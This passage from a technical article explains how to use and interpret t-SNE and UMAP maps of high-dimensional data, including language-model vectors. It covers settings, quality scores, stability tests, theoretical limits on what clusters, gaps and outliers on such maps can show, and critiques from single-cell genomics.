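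The advice helps less on the Wikipedia vectors, which are the closest to what people plot from language models. The first two principal components hold only 6.6% of the variance, and PCA's distance correlation is hardly better than t-SNE's. Multidimensional scaling preserves distances best, but de Bodt and colleagues describe its map as fuzzy and without useful structure, because the original distances are nearly all alike. No flat map shows large distances well for such data, and a researcher who needs them should compute them from the original vectors. t-SNE and UMAP do show meaningful topics, such as video games and mathematics. UMAP separates the large topics more clearly, while t-SNE reveals smaller ones, such as individual countries.

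Several methods aim for a compromise. PHATE measures distance by random walks on the neighbour graph and then applies multidimensional scaling to those distances. It suits data that vary continuously. On cells from developing brain tissue, it showed the course of development, which t-SNE and UMAP broke into clusters. Its distance correlation there was 0.72, compared with 0.67 for t-SNE. But on the Wikipedia paragraphs, it was the worst of the five methods at preserving distances. PaCMAP sets the broad layout early in the run by adding an attraction between moderately distant pairs, which it later removes. UMATO first arranges a small set of well-connected points and then fits the others around them.

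densMAP addresses a different problem, the loss of density. It adds a term to UMAP's loss so that points with distant neighbours in the original space also get more room on the map. It is the natural choice for asking whether one group is more varied than another. De Bodt and colleagues didn't test densMAP, PaCMAP or UMATO, so there are no comparable figures for them here.

Trying a second method often reveals that the first was wrong for the question, and De Bodt and colleagues recommend looking at several. A gap that appears in the UMAP map but not in the PCA map needs checking in the original space. It may still be real, since PCA can lay two groups on top of each other.

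### Perplexity, starting positions and random seed

*How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg and colleagues, 2016), an interactive article, contains the best-known demonstrations of what perplexity does, using simple artificial data. With two well-separated clusters, perplexities from 5 to 50 showed both clusters. At 2 they broke into small clumps, and at 100, which was too large for the number of points, they merged. Another example had three clusters of 50 points each, two close together and the third much farther away. At low perplexities, the three appeared about equally far apart, while a perplexity of 50 showed the true arrangement. With 200 points per cluster, no perplexity tested, up to 100, showed it.

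A setting that works on a sample can therefore fail on the full dataset. Real data also contain clusters of many sizes, and no single perplexity suits them all. UMAP's number of neighbours has the same role and needs the same caution. Too small a value produces many little clumps that move or vanish when the value rises slightly, and too large a value merges small groups into big ones. De Bodt and colleagues advise varying this setting deliberately but leaving technical settings, such as those of the optimiser, at their defaults. Different values of the main setting bring out different aspects of the data. They did change a few technical settings to suit the data; for example, they ran UMAP for longer on the Wikipedia paragraphs so that the layout could settle.

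The 2016 demonstrations started from random positions, which was then normal for t-SNE. UMAP started from a layout computed from the data, and Becht and colleagues concluded in 2019 that it preserved global structure better. Kobak and Linderman repeated the comparison with matched starting positions in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure* (2021), and UMAP's advantage disappeared. The two methods preserved global structure equally poorly from random starts and equally well from informative ones. The t-SNE programs openTSNE and FIt-SNE now start from PCA by default.

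A bad starting layout usually shows up as one known group split between two distant parts of the map. In an example from openTSNE's user guide *Preserving global structure*, standard t-SNE put points of one colour at both the top and the bottom. Starting from PCA brought them closer together, and also using cosine distance worked better still.

Starting t-SNE from PCA gives it only the information in the PCA components used. If two components hold 6.6% of the variance, the arrangement of clusters that t-SNE takes from them deserves little trust. Runs that share a start also tend to resemble one another, so their agreement is weak evidence for the arrangement. To test it, a researcher should change both the start and the random seed, which controls the remaining chance steps. A researcher who tries ten seeds and shows the prettiest map should tell readers, because the seed is then a chosen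 setting.

### Scoring a map

*Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots* (2026) distinguishes *false neighbours*, which are close on the map but not in the data, from *missing neighbours*, which are close in the data but not on the map. *Trustworthiness* measures the harm from false neighbours. For *n* points and neighbourhoods of size *k*, *In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization* (2023) gives it as

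*T*(*k*) = 1 − [2 ÷ (*nk*(2*n* − 3*k* − 1))] Σᵢ Σⱼ (*r*(*i*, *j*) − *k*)

The inner sum runs over the false neighbours of point *i*, which are the points *j* among its *k* nearest on the map but not among its *k* nearest in the data. The rank *r*(*i*, *j*) is 1 if *j* is *i*'s nearest neighbour in the data, 2 if it is the next nearest, and so on. *Continuity* has the same formula with data and map exchanged, so the sum runs over missing neighbours and the ranks come from the map. Both scores equal 1 if every point has the same *k* nearest neighbours on the map as in the data.

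Suppose five points A, B, C, D and E lie on a line at 0, 1, 3, 7 and 12. A bad map leaves the first four in place but moves E to −0.5, next to A. With *k* = 1, the factor in front of the sum is 2 ÷ (5 × 6), or 1/15. The map wrongly makes A and E each other's nearest neighbours. In the data, each is only the other's fourth-nearest point, so each adds 4 − 1 = 3 to the sum, and trustworthiness is 1 − 6/15 = 0.6. For continuity, A's true nearest neighbour, B, is second-nearest on the map and adds 1, while E's true nearest neighbour, D, is fourth-nearest and adds 3. Continuity is 1 − 4/15, or about 0.73.

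These scores make a map look better than it is. If *k* is small compared with *n*, a completely random map has a trustworthiness of about 0.5, not 0. In a large dataset, a false neighbour also barely lowers the score unless it comes from very far away. Suppose that in a map of 10,000 points, with *k* = 10, all ten neighbours of every point are false and have an average true rank of 110. Trustworthiness is still 1 − 200/19,969, or 0.99. The share of neighbours kept, which de Bodt and colleagues report, would be 0. The share expected by chance is *k*/(*n* − 1), or about 0.00002 for their Wikipedia data. UMAP keeps 8% of the nearest neighbours in that data, which is nearly 4,000 times the chance value but still leaves 92% missing.

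Two measures of the same property can also rank methods differently. De Bodt and colleagues computed a second measure of distance preservation, σ-distortion. It divides each distance on the map by the original distance, rescales these ratios to average 1 and takes their variance, so lower is better. In all four datasets, PCA does better than t-SNE on distance correlation but worse on σ-distortion. On the Wikipedia data, σ-distortion is 0.28 for PCA and 0.22 for t-SNE. This is probably because PCA puts many points that are far apart in the original data almost on top of one another, which makes some ratios close to zero, while t-SNE spreads the points out.

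Researchers can skew a comparison, even without bad intent, through what they choose to report. A neighbour score can favour t-SNE, while distance correlation can favour PCA. They can also try many seeds, settings and values of *k* and publish only the best result. The *silhouette score* is especially easy to inflate when it is calculated from the map alone. For each point it is (*b* − *a*) ÷ max(*a*, *b*), where *a* is the average distance to the other points in its cluster and *b* is the average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 3, the score is 0.67. Squeezing the cluster to half its size raises the score to 0.83 without adding any information about the data, and UMAP squeezes clusters anyway.

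*Class Angular Distortion Index for Dimensionality Reduction* (Gunaratne, Kobourov and Miller, 2026) shows how wrong the resulting ranking can be, using data that lie on five nested spheres. The silhouette score ranks UMAP's map first, although that map draws the spheres as separate blobs and loses the nesting. A label-based version of trustworthiness and continuity, which compares the centres of the groups, ranks a random projection first because all five spheres have the same centre. The paper proposes a score based on angles instead, and the map ranked first by that score comes from the paper's own method, which optimises it.

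The researcher should therefore choose the score in advance and match it to the question. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) also advise matching the score to the question in *Unveiling High-dimensional Backstage*. Even then, the score works better for comparing maps than for judging one on its own. De Bodt and colleagues point out that researchers usually don't know the best score a given dataset allows, so they often can't tell whether a map is good enough.

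### Rerunning the map and disturbing the data

The simplest stability test is to rerun the same program with a different seed. Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, did this for UMAP on 31 datasets at default settings. They made 1,000 maps of each dataset with fewer than 100,000 points, 100 maps of each larger dataset with fewer than two million, and 10 maps of each of the rest. They compared each map with the first by *Procrustes distance*, the mismatch that remains after shifting, turning and resizing one map to fit the other as closely as possible.

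Stability varied greatly between datasets. For one artificial dataset of circles, even the apparent number of clusters changed from run to run. A large Procrustes distance isn't always serious. If two clusters swap places, the distance is large, but every point may keep its neighbours, so the change doesn't affect someone who only wants to read neighbourhoods.

A stable map can still be wrong. Nylund and colleagues also mapped points from a three-dimensional bell curve, which has one smooth centre and no clusters. The median of 1,000 maps was almost identical to a single map, yet all of them showed dense and sparse patches that are not in the distribution. UMAP was turning random gaps in the sample into structure. Rerunning a method can reveal errors from its random steps, but not errors it makes every time.

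Detecting the patches requires changing the data. Nylund and colleagues found that adding 1% or 5% noise before each run and taking the median map reduced such overfitting and left average quality scores about the same. Heavier noise, or mapping only a sample of the points, damaged local structure but often improved scores for clusters and large-scale layout.

*A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* (Hasan, Jo and Fujiwara, 2026) tested how sensitive PCA, multidimensional scaling, t-SNE and UMAP are to changes in the data, using five datasets. It changed the data in three ways: resampling the points, duplicating up to 10% of them with a preference for outliers, and adding noise of up to 2% of the data's range. It made ten altered datasets at each strength and ran t-SNE and UMAP on each with five seeds.

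Rerunning PCA on the same data always gives the same map, because it has no random steps that matter, but a small change to the data can still alter the map. In a dataset of 6,188 cells from the worm *C. elegans*, duplicating 1% of the points removed all but one of the developmental paths that PCA had shown clearly. Duplicating 10% reduced continuity for the most sensitive cells from 0.87 to 0.76. Multidimensional scaling improved with the same duplication, perhaps because the copies gave more weight to rare cells that had previously had little influence on the map. t-SNE generally had higher trustworthiness and continuity than UMAP, but 2% noise also blurred t-SNE's paths and made some of them collapse towards the centre.

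Another reason not to rely on scores is that trustworthiness and continuity don't measure whether a path is visible. In the same experiment, on the undisturbed worm data, multidimensional scaling had higher trustworthiness than PCA and similar or slightly lower continuity, but several of the known paths were easier to see in the PCA map.

Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, tested whether people would draw the same conclusions from different maps. They reduced tables of data with nine methods, ran a clustering program on the results, and repeated each analysis 100 times on random subsets. They compared clusterings using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for agreement by chance. Most pairs of methods scored around 0.5, so the clusters a researcher finds depend a good deal on the method. t-SNE scored above 0.7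 with both PCA and UMAP, but PCA and UMAP scored lower with each other.

Their results include another case of stability without accuracy. On a breast cancer dataset, every method's clusters were moderately stable across the repeats but matched the known classes no better than chance. Stability also depends on the measure. Of the nine methods, an autoencoder gave the most consistent nearest neighbours but the least consistent clusters. The data were ordinary tables rather than a model's activation vectors, so the numbers may not apply to activations, but the same test can be used on them and requires only repeated runs.

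### Moving a single point

Repeated runs show that a map changes, but not always why. In *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, Liu, Ma and Zhong (2025) fixed every dot in a finished map and worked out where the method would place one new input. They then moved that input gradually through the original space to see whether its dot also moved gradually. They call the rule that gives each possible input a position on the map the *LOO-map*, after the statistical technique of leaving one observation out.

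Freezing the other dots is reasonable only if one input hardly affects them. Liu and colleagues checked this by deleting single points and rerunning the program. The total movement of the dots was about 3% to 4% of the layout's overall size with 5,000 points, and 4% to 7% with 1,000 points.

Liu and colleagues then sampled 500 points from two overlapping clouds and moved a new input along the straight line between the centres. Its dot on the map moved little for most of the way, but jumped from one cluster to the other between 47% and 48% of the way along. They call this an *overconfidence-inducing discontinuity*, because inputs that belong about equally to both groups end up firmly inside one of them.

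A short calculation explains the jump. Put the centres of two distant clusters on the map at θ and −θ, and let ε measure how much more the new input resembles the cluster at θ. For a dot at position *y* near the middle, the force is approximately

(*y*∥ − *y*⊥ + εθ) ÷ ‖θ‖²

where *y*∥ is the part of *y* along the line joining the clusters and *y*⊥ is the part at right angles to it. The minus sign pulls the dot onto the line, but the first term pushes it away from the middle, so it can't rest there any more than a ball can rest on a ridge. A tiny change in ε decides which way it falls. Empty space between two t-SNE clusters is therefore poor evidence that intermediate inputs don't exist.

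Liu and colleagues found another fault, the *fracture-inducing discontinuity*, at a perplexity of 5. At this setting the loss has many small dips, and dots get stuck in them and form small clusters in arbitrary places. Larger perplexities usually smooth out the dips.

Liu and colleagues offer a score for each fault. The *perturbation score* is how far a point's dot moves when its input moves a moderate distance, and it flags dots whose cluster membership is doubtful. The *singularity score* measures how sensitive the dot's position is to extremely small movements of the input, and it flags fractures. As perplexity rises, the highest singularity scores drop quickly and then level off. Liu and colleagues recommend a perplexity around the point where the scores start to level off, and no smaller.

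For 421 mouse stem cells, Liu and colleagues' rule gave a perplexity of 25. DynamicViz, which resamples the data, gave 20, and scDEED, which tests whether the map preserves neighbourhoods better than chance, gave 3. For a mouse brain dataset, the rule gave 95 and other tools gave 10 or 145. The maps at 95 and 145 preserved neighbourhoods about equally well. Automatic selection is useful for ruling out values that are much too small, but there is no single correct perplexity.

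Liu and colleagues tested the perturbation score on representations from an image classifier trained on ten classes of everyday objects and animals. They gave the classifier photographs of textures, which belong to none of those classes. t-SNE put a number of the textures inside the clusters for deer, trucks and cars, although in the original space they resembled both the class and the other textures. When a misplaced texture was compared with a genuine member of the cluster, the texture had the higher score about 75% of the time (guessing would give 50%). The score can therefore help choose which points to inspect, but it isn't accurate enough to correct the map. It is also slow. On a laptop, the exact version took 35 seconds per point, and a version with shortcuts took about half a second. The singularity scores for 5,000 points took 16 seconds in total.

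### Publishing the map

De Bodt and colleagues' 20 best practices also cover the finished figure. They advise plotting both axes at the same scale, which most software doesn't do by default, and removing the tick marks from t-SNE and UMAP maps, because ticks suggest that a reader can measure distances. Drawing small, partly transparent dots in random order keeps one group from hiding another. For PCA, the axis labels should give each component's share of the variance.

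The colours in their own UMAP map of Wikipedia come from a clustering program that they ran on the map itself, and they warn that these clusters serve only as annotation. Colours chosen this way will always match the visible islands and so can't confirm that the islands are real. They also advise against using a two-dimensional map as input for any further analysis, and recommend clustering higher-dimensional data instead.

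The text accompanying a map should name the program, its version and every setting, including the distance measure, any preliminary PCA and the starting positions. If the map supports an important claim, de Bodt and colleagues recommend also reporting a quality measure, such as the share of neighbours the map preserves. They also ask researchers to report the range of settings they tried and to put maps made with other methods or settings in the supplement.

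## What a finished t-SNE or UMAP plot can and cannot tell you

Viewers of a finished map usually want to know whether the data contain clusters, how distinct, far apart, large or dense those clusters are, and which points are outliers. Mathematicians have proved results about most of these questions, nearly all for t-SNE. If the data contain distinct enough clusters, t-SNE shows them. But a viewer has to reason from the map back to the data, which is much less secure.

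### Distinct clusters do appear on the map

The main guarantees cover early exaggeration, the opening phase in which t-SNE multiplies every attraction by a constant. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, Provably*, assumed that any two points in the same cluster have at least a certain minimum affinity, that the exaggeration and the step size suit the number of points, and that all the dots start in a tiny square. They proved that the dots of a cluster then contract exponentially fast, until the cluster's diameter is at most

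*c* × *h* × (α*S* + 1/*n*)

where *h* is the step size, α the exaggeration, *n* the number of points, *S* a point's total affinity to points in other clusters, and *c* a constant. Clusters with little affinity to the rest of the data therefore shrink to tiny balls. One cluster can meet the conditions even if others in the same dataset don't.

This leaves open whether two clusters might contract onto the same spot. Linderman and Steinerberger thought that extremely unlikely after a random start. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, proved that t-SNE keeps clusters apart if they are compact and well separated. A cluster is compact if, for some value *b*, no squared distance between its points is smaller than *b*/(1 + γ) and every point has at least 51% of the cluster within a squared distance of *b*. Two clusters are well separated if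 every squared distance between them is at least 1 + γ log *n* times the larger of their two values of *b*, where *n* is the total number of points. With γ = 0.05 and 10,000 points, points in different clusters have to be about 21% farther apart than points in the same cluster. If there are not too many clusters and none is very small, there is at least a 99% probability that the dots of each cluster end up at most half as far from one another as from any dot outside it.

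These conditions are fairly mild in high dimensions. Round Gaussian clouds with a spread of 1 in each of *m* dimensions have a radius of about √*m*, but their centres need to be only about *m*^¼ apart, leaving aside constants and logarithms. In 768 dimensions that is roughly 5, compared with a radius of 28. The fourth root appears because the squared distance between two points in the same cloud varies by about √(8*m*). Moving the centres *s* apart adds about *s*² to the squared distances between points in different clouds, and *s*² exceeds this variation once *s* is a small multiple of *m*^¼. Arora and colleagues illustrate t-SNE's advantage over linear methods with ten clouds whose centres are half a radius apart, which t-SNE separates and PCA merges.

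The guarantees don't quite describe ordinary use. Arora and colleagues' theorem needs an exaggeration larger than √*n*, while common programs use 12, and it covers only the early phase, before the dots spread out into their final positions. Linderman and Steinerberger's conditions hold for the standard settings only up to about 20,000 points. Bergam and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which t-SNE failed to show clear clusters in real datasets, even after reasonable tuning. These datasets did not meet Arora and colleagues' separation conditions. A map without islands is therefore weak evidence that the data have no clusters.

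Linderman and Steinerberger also showed that, with suitable settings, t-SNE's early phase behaves like *spectral clustering*, a standard technique that uses linear algebra on a table of similarities to find groups. They warn that it is therefore risky to use one method to confirm the other's results.

### Clusters on the map may be very weak in the data

The reverse inference fails because t-SNE's affinities don't change when we add the same amount to every squared distance. In the earlier example, point A has three neighbours, B, C and D, at squared distances of 1, 4 and 4. Suppose we add 100 to each:

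| Pair | Distance before | Distance after | Affinity from A, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 10.05 | 0.91 |
| A and C | 2 | 10.20 | 0.045 |
| A and D | 2 | 10.20 | 0.045 |

With 2σ² = 1, the height of the bell curve at B drops from e⁻¹ to e⁻¹⁰¹, a factor of e⁻¹⁰⁰. The heights at C and D shrink by the same factor, and so does the sum of the three, so the factor cancels in the division and the affinities stay the same. This happens at every other width too, so the search for the right perplexity also returns the same σ. C used to be twice as far from A as B was, and is now only about 1.5% farther, but t-SNE uses the data only through the affinities, so this change can't affect the plot.

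Points with these new distances exist for any dataset and any constant, if we allow enough dimensions. We give each point an extra coordinate of its own, which is √50 for that point and 0 for all the others. Any two points then differ by √50 in two of the new coordinates, which adds 50 + 50 = 100 to their squared distance.

Bergam and colleagues use this to build *impostor* datasets. They scale down the squared distances between points in a real dataset, add 1 to each, and find new points with the resulting distances, which are nearly equal. They proved that, for any clustered dataset and any fraction ε between 0 and 1, some impostor has ε times the original's average silhouette score but exactly the same set of possible final t-SNE maps at every perplexity. A map with a perfect silhouette score of 1 can therefore come from data with a score of 0.9 or 0.001. They proved similar results for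 two other common measures of cluster strength.

They tried this on a well-known dataset of gene activity in 2,638 cells, already reduced to 50 dimensions. The t-SNE maps of the real cells and the impostor looked almost identical, even though the distances between the impostor's points were almost all equal. PCA maps revealed the difference. In a smaller example with 100 points in 100 dimensions, t-SNE produced two tight clusters with a silhouette score of 0.918, but the same two groups scored only 0.006 in the original space.

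Running PCA first makes the invariance inexact, but datasets with very different silhouette scores can still produce similar maps. Bergam and colleagues found examples with 1,000 points from two Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions.

UMAP has nearly the same weakness. Its weights depend on how much farther away a neighbour is than the nearest one, so adding a constant to the plain distances changes nothing. Adding a constant to the squared distances can change the weights a little, but it doesn't change which points are neighbours, and the map depends mainly on that. In Bergam and colleagues' test, UMAP's map of the single-cell impostor had much the same clusters as its map of the real cells, but in different positions.

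### Are these clusters false?

Bergam and colleagues' description of such clusters as false positives is debatable. Adding a constant to the squared distances never changes which of two distances is larger, so every point in an impostor dataset has the same neighbours, in the same order, as in the original. A clustering method that uses only the order of the distances therefore finds the same groups in both datasets. One example is single linkage, which repeatedly merges the two groups with the closest pair of points.

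The silhouette score, by contrast, depends on ratios of distances, so it can be close to zero for groups that are easy to tell apart. The two clouds in 300 dimensions described earlier have a silhouette score of only about 0.07, although a straight cut separates them almost perfectly.

The invariance can be useful. Independent noise with variance *v* in each of *m* dimensions adds roughly the same amount, 2*mv* on average, to every squared distance. t-SNE discards this shared amount, which brings the map closer to what the data would give without noise. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge this benefit, which earlier researchers had pointed out, and their experiments illustrate it. They drew two Gaussian clouds in 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 dimensions. The distances became more nearly equal as the dimension grew, but t-SNE still correctly showed two clusters.

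But t-SNE removes only the part of the noise that all pairs share. The noise also varies from pair to pair, and when all the distances are nearly equal, even small variations can determine the map. Bergam and colleagues proved that any two maps t-SNE can produce for a given number of points, however different they look, can come from two datasets with nearly identical distances. The corresponding squared distances can agree to within 1%, or any other chosen percentage, however small. As a demonstration, they started with 200 equidistant points and changed the squared distances by no more than 1%. Different changes produced strikingly different t-SNE maps, and UMAP was just as unstable on the same datasets.

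An island on the map may therefore reflect a small but real difference or an accident of the sample. Labels can help tell which. t-SNE and UMAP compute positions without using labels, so if labels chosen in advance match the islands on a map with many points, the original vectors must contain information about those labels. Even then, the gap between the islands doesn't show how large the difference is. A language model's vectors for legal and medical texts could form two tight islands whether the distances between the topics were twice the distances within them or only a few percent greater.

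### One added point can hide two clusters

Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two well-separated Gaussian clouds in 2,000 dimensions. t-SNE showed two clusters. When they added one point at the mean of all the others, the two clusters were no longer visible in the t-SNE map, but the PCA map hardly changed. The same thing happened with 1,000 and 5,000 points.

Suppose the squared distances are about 4,000 within a cloud and 4,400 between clouds. Subtracting the same constant from every squared distance doesn't change the t-SNE result, so these are equivalent to 0 and 400, a very clear contrast. Now add a new point at the mean. The squared distance from the mean to any point is about half the average squared distance between two points, so the new point is at a squared distance of about 2,100 from every other point and becomes their nearest neighbour. Subtracting 2,100 now leaves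 0 for the new point, 1,900 for points in the same cloud and 2,300 for points in different clouds. The squared distances between clouds are now only about 1.2 times those within a cloud, and every point is also strongly attracted to the same dot in the middle.

The strength of that attraction depends on the perplexity. Bergam and colleagues proved their sharpest result for a perplexity of 1, at which each point's affinity goes entirely to its nearest neighbour. They constructed two datasets, one with a silhouette score of 0 and the other with a score of 0.42, that become indistinguishable to t-SNE after one point is added to each. A perplexity of 1 is too low for practical use, but the experiments produced similar damage at ordinary settings.

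They also tested vectors that RoBERTa, a language model released in 2019, had produced from 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Each vector had 1,024 numbers. They added 220 artificial vectors, each the average of a cluster centre and ten randomly chosen articles. Adding these vectors halved the silhouette score of the real articles on the t-SNE map, measured with the true topics as clusters.

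Bergam and colleagues chose the added vectors to disrupt the maps, so their experiments don't show how often ordinary data contain such points. But these points are hubs, and Nielsen and colleagues found hubs among language models' own vectors. When a map shows no clusters, it is worth looking for hubs and redrawing the map without them. UMAP was less sensitive to a single added point, but several could still change the shapes of its clusters considerably.

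### The gaps between clusters

*Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports that analysts frequently use these maps to study relationships between clusters, although the maps often misrepresent the distances between them. Arora and colleagues' proof that the clusters stay apart helps explain this misrepresentation. In the proof, the random start places the cluster centres slightly apart and the early phase hardly moves them, so the clusters end that phase in largely the same random arrangement they started in.

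An artificial dataset that Bergam and colleagues use in one of their proofs makes it possible to calculate a gap exactly. It has two groups of equal size, and all the points within a group are identical. For this dataset t-SNE can match every affinity perfectly, so the result has nothing to do with poor optimisation. If the groups are a distance of 1 apart in the data, the gap on the perfect map is

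√(exp(1 / 2σ²) − 1)

where σ is the width that t-SNE chose to fit the perplexity. If we move the groups a thousand times farther apart, σ also grows a thousandfold and the gap stays the same. With 100 points in each group, the formula gives:

| Perplexity | Gap on the map, for any distance in the data |
|---|---|
| 105 | 10 |
| 135 | 3 |
| 188 | 1 |

At the usual perplexities of 5 to 50, the affinity between the two groups is practically zero, so the cost keeps falling as the groups move apart. The size of the gap therefore depends on when the program stops. Clusters in real data usually have some affinity to one another, and the gaps between them can contain a little information, but the viewer can't separate it from the effects of the settings and the starting positions.

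### The size, density and shape of a cluster

The area of a cluster in a t-SNE or UMAP plot is no more reliable than the distance between clusters, because both methods discard density. Jeon and colleagues found that densMAP and UMATO preserve distances and cluster density better than t-SNE and UMAP do.

Shapes can come from the method too. *t-SNE, Forceful Colorings and Mean Field Limits* models how t-SNE draws a single, perfectly uniform cluster with a very large number of points. The model predicts a thin ring, although nothing in the data is ring-shaped, and numerical experiments support the prediction. t-SNE can also lose a shape that is in the data. Linderman and Steinerberger ran it with default settings on points along a simple line in three dimensions, and the random start left the line tangled in a way that the rest of the run couldn't undo. A stronger exaggeration recovered the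 line.

More data might not stabilize a map's appearance. According to *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization* (2026), researchers still understand little about whether maps of separate samples from the same source become similar as the samples grow.

### Outliers

Bergam and colleagues measure how extreme an outlier is by finding the widest empty strip, with flat, parallel sides, that separates it from all the other points. They divide the strip's width by the largest distance between any two of the other points, or by 1 if that distance is less than 1. The result, the *outlier number*, has no upper limit in the original space. They proved that it can't exceed about 3.266 on a finished t-SNE map with many points, whatever the data. For example, if the other dots span 10 units on the map, the strip can't be wider than about 33 units, even if the outlier is a million times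 farther away in the original space.

The limit exists because t-SNE gives every point a total affinity of at least 1/(2*n*). On the map, a dot's affinities shrink as it moves away from the others. Beyond a certain distance, their total falls below that minimum, so attraction exceeds repulsion and pulls the dot back.

In practice the suppression is much stronger than the theorem requires. Bergam and colleagues rarely found an outlier number above 0.2 in t-SNE plots, which would be a strip 2 units wide in the same example. Some outliers landed among the other dots. They also tested a sample of 5,050 card transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, with 30 measurements each. In the original space, a flat boundary could separate each fraud from the legitimate transactions. t-SNE mixed the frauds with the rest, while PCA kept most of them separate.

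This insensitivity also has an advantage. When Bergam and colleagues added 1,100 distant outliers to the 2,225 BBC articles, t-SNE's topic clusters remained as clear as before. In a similar test with two Gaussian clouds, up to 100 outliers dominated the PCA map and hid the clusters, while t-SNE absorbed the outliers into them. PCA is therefore better for finding outliers, and t-SNE for seeing clusters despite them. UMAP also suppresses outliers, but it tends to place them deep inside clusters, so an unusual input can look like a typical member of a group. t-SNE usually leaves outliers at the edge.

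### Neighbours

t-SNE and UMAP sacrifice distances to keep neighbours together, but even the neighbourhoods in a plot are not fully reliable. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) proved in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* that, for almost all inputs, no method can preserve neighbourhoods completely in a fixed, low number of dimensions.

A two-dimensional plot cannot always show correctly which points are neighbours. Suppose a point has six neighbours, no two of which are neighbours of each other. The plot should place all six dots within some distance *r* of the central dot and more than *r* from one another. This is impossible because at least two of the six must lie in directions no more than 60 degrees apart from the centre, which puts them within *r* of each other. A space with more dimensions has room for more than five such neighbours, but the number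 is always limited.

Snoeck and colleagues treat a dataset as a graph with a link between each pair of neighbours. A map preserves the graph if every pair of neighbours is closer than some distance *r* and every other pair is at least α*r* apart. With α = 1, a viewer could recover all the neighbours with a ruler. A smaller α allows some overlap. For more than 82 points, they proved that all but a tiny share of possible graphs, at most 2 to the power −*n*/5, need a dimension of at least

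(log *n* − 2 log 2) ÷ (2 log(8/α))

The bound grows without limit as points are added, so no fixed number of dimensions is enough, but it grows slowly. The formula uses a general definition of dimension in which a flat page counts as 3, and with α = 1 it rules out a page only above about a million points. An older theorem that Snoeck and colleagues cite is more relevant to smaller datasets. It shows that in ordinary Euclidean space with α = 1, almost all graphs with *n* ≥ 37 points need at least *n*/15 dimensions, which means at least 14 for 200 points.

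The qualification "almost all graphs" matters because a typical graph of this kind links each point to about half the others, in no particular pattern, whereas real representations are usually more orderly. Snoeck and colleagues extended the result to graphs in which every point has the same small number of neighbours, and to graphs with clusters. In both cases the required dimension still grows with the number of points, though for overlapping maps the minimum falls as the clusters become more distinct. The theorem guarantees that some neighbourhoods are wrong, but it doesn't guarantee that many are. Measurements such as de Bodt and colleagues' counts of preserved neighbours are more informative about how many are wrong.

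Even inside a correctly drawn cluster, the arrangement of the dots may mean little. In *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, Li and Mossel (2026) proved that if all the points are equidistant, the map that minimizes t-SNE's objective puts every dot on the same spot. The same is nearly true for random points on a high-dimensional sphere if t-SNE uses one fixed kernel width for all of them. The sphere result doesn't directly apply to practical programs, because they adjust the width to fit the perplexity, which makes the affinities of nearly equidistant points much less uniform.

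Li and Mossel then removed a thin band around the sphere's equator, leaving two separate caps. By their theorem, the best map is still almost a single spot, but Arora and colleagues' result suggests that t-SNE should separate the caps. Li and Mossel's numerical experiments mostly support a way to reconcile the two results, in which t-SNE separates the caps but places most dots within each cap next to points that were not close to them in the data. A map can therefore show an input in the correct cluster but with the wrong neighbours.

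### What a viewer may conclude

The table applies to both methods, although most of the proofs cover only t-SNE. "Needs a check" means that a conclusion drawn from the map is tentative until confirmed with the original vectors.

| Reading | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Labels chosen in advance match the islands, so the vectors contain information about the labels | Supported, if there are many points | The methods don't use the labels |
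| There are islands, so the data contain clusters | Needs a check | Tiny differences or chance variation can produce islands |
| There are no islands, so the data contain no clusters | Unsupported | Real clusters may fail the conditions of the guarantees, and hubs can hide them |
| The islands are tight and far apart, so the clusters are very distinct | Unsupported | Nearly equidistant data can give the same map |
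| Cluster A is closer to B than to C | Needs a check | Gaps depend on the starting positions and the settings |
| A larger island means a more varied group | Unsupported | The methods discard density |
| The dots form a ring or a strand, so the data do too | Needs a check | The method can create or tangle such shapes |
| A dot far from the rest is an outlier | Needs a check | Its position is a poor guide to its original distance |
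| No dot stands apart, so there are no outliers | Unsupported | Both methods pull outliers towards the other points |
| Two adjacent dots are close neighbours in the data | Needs a check | Many neighbours on the map are false, even within a real cluster |

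## Deciding whether to use such a plot at all

If most readings of a t-SNE or UMAP map need checking against the original vectors, a researcher might do better to skip the map and start with the vectors. Much of the debate about whether to use these maps comes from single-cell genomics, where each point is a cell and its coordinates are the activity levels of thousands of genes. According to *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings*, published in 2026, the maps are still central to biology and still controversial. The best figures on misuse come from visual analytics, a field that builds interactive software for exploring data. Little of this evidence concerns neural networks' activation vectors, so the figures may not apply to them.

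### The elephant

Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, make the best-known case against the maps. They first listed each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the original space and on the map, and calculated the *Jaccard distance* between the two lists, which is the fraction of all the listed cells that appear on only one list. For t-SNE and UMAP the average was consistently above 0.7. A distance of 0.7 means that just over half the neighbours were lost, not 70%, because two lists of 30 that share 14 cells contain 46 different cells, 32 of which are on only one list, and 32/46 is about 0.70. The maps therefore kept, on average, fewer than about 14 of the 30 neighbours.

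t-SNE and UMAP weren't responsible for all of this loss. The usual first step, PCA down to 50 dimensions, also replaced many of the neighbours, although skipping it often made the maps worse. Even compared with the data after PCA, the maps had an average Jaccard distance above 0.8, which means that they kept at most ten neighbours in 30.

The maps also preserved larger distances poorly. Chari and Pachter ranked the cell types by their distance from one another, and the rankings on the maps had a correlation of at most 0.4 with those in the original space. They also picked out small groups in which the cells were all about equally far from one another, some tightly packed and others widely spaced. UMAP scattered both kinds of group in the same way, so a viewer couldn't tell them apart.

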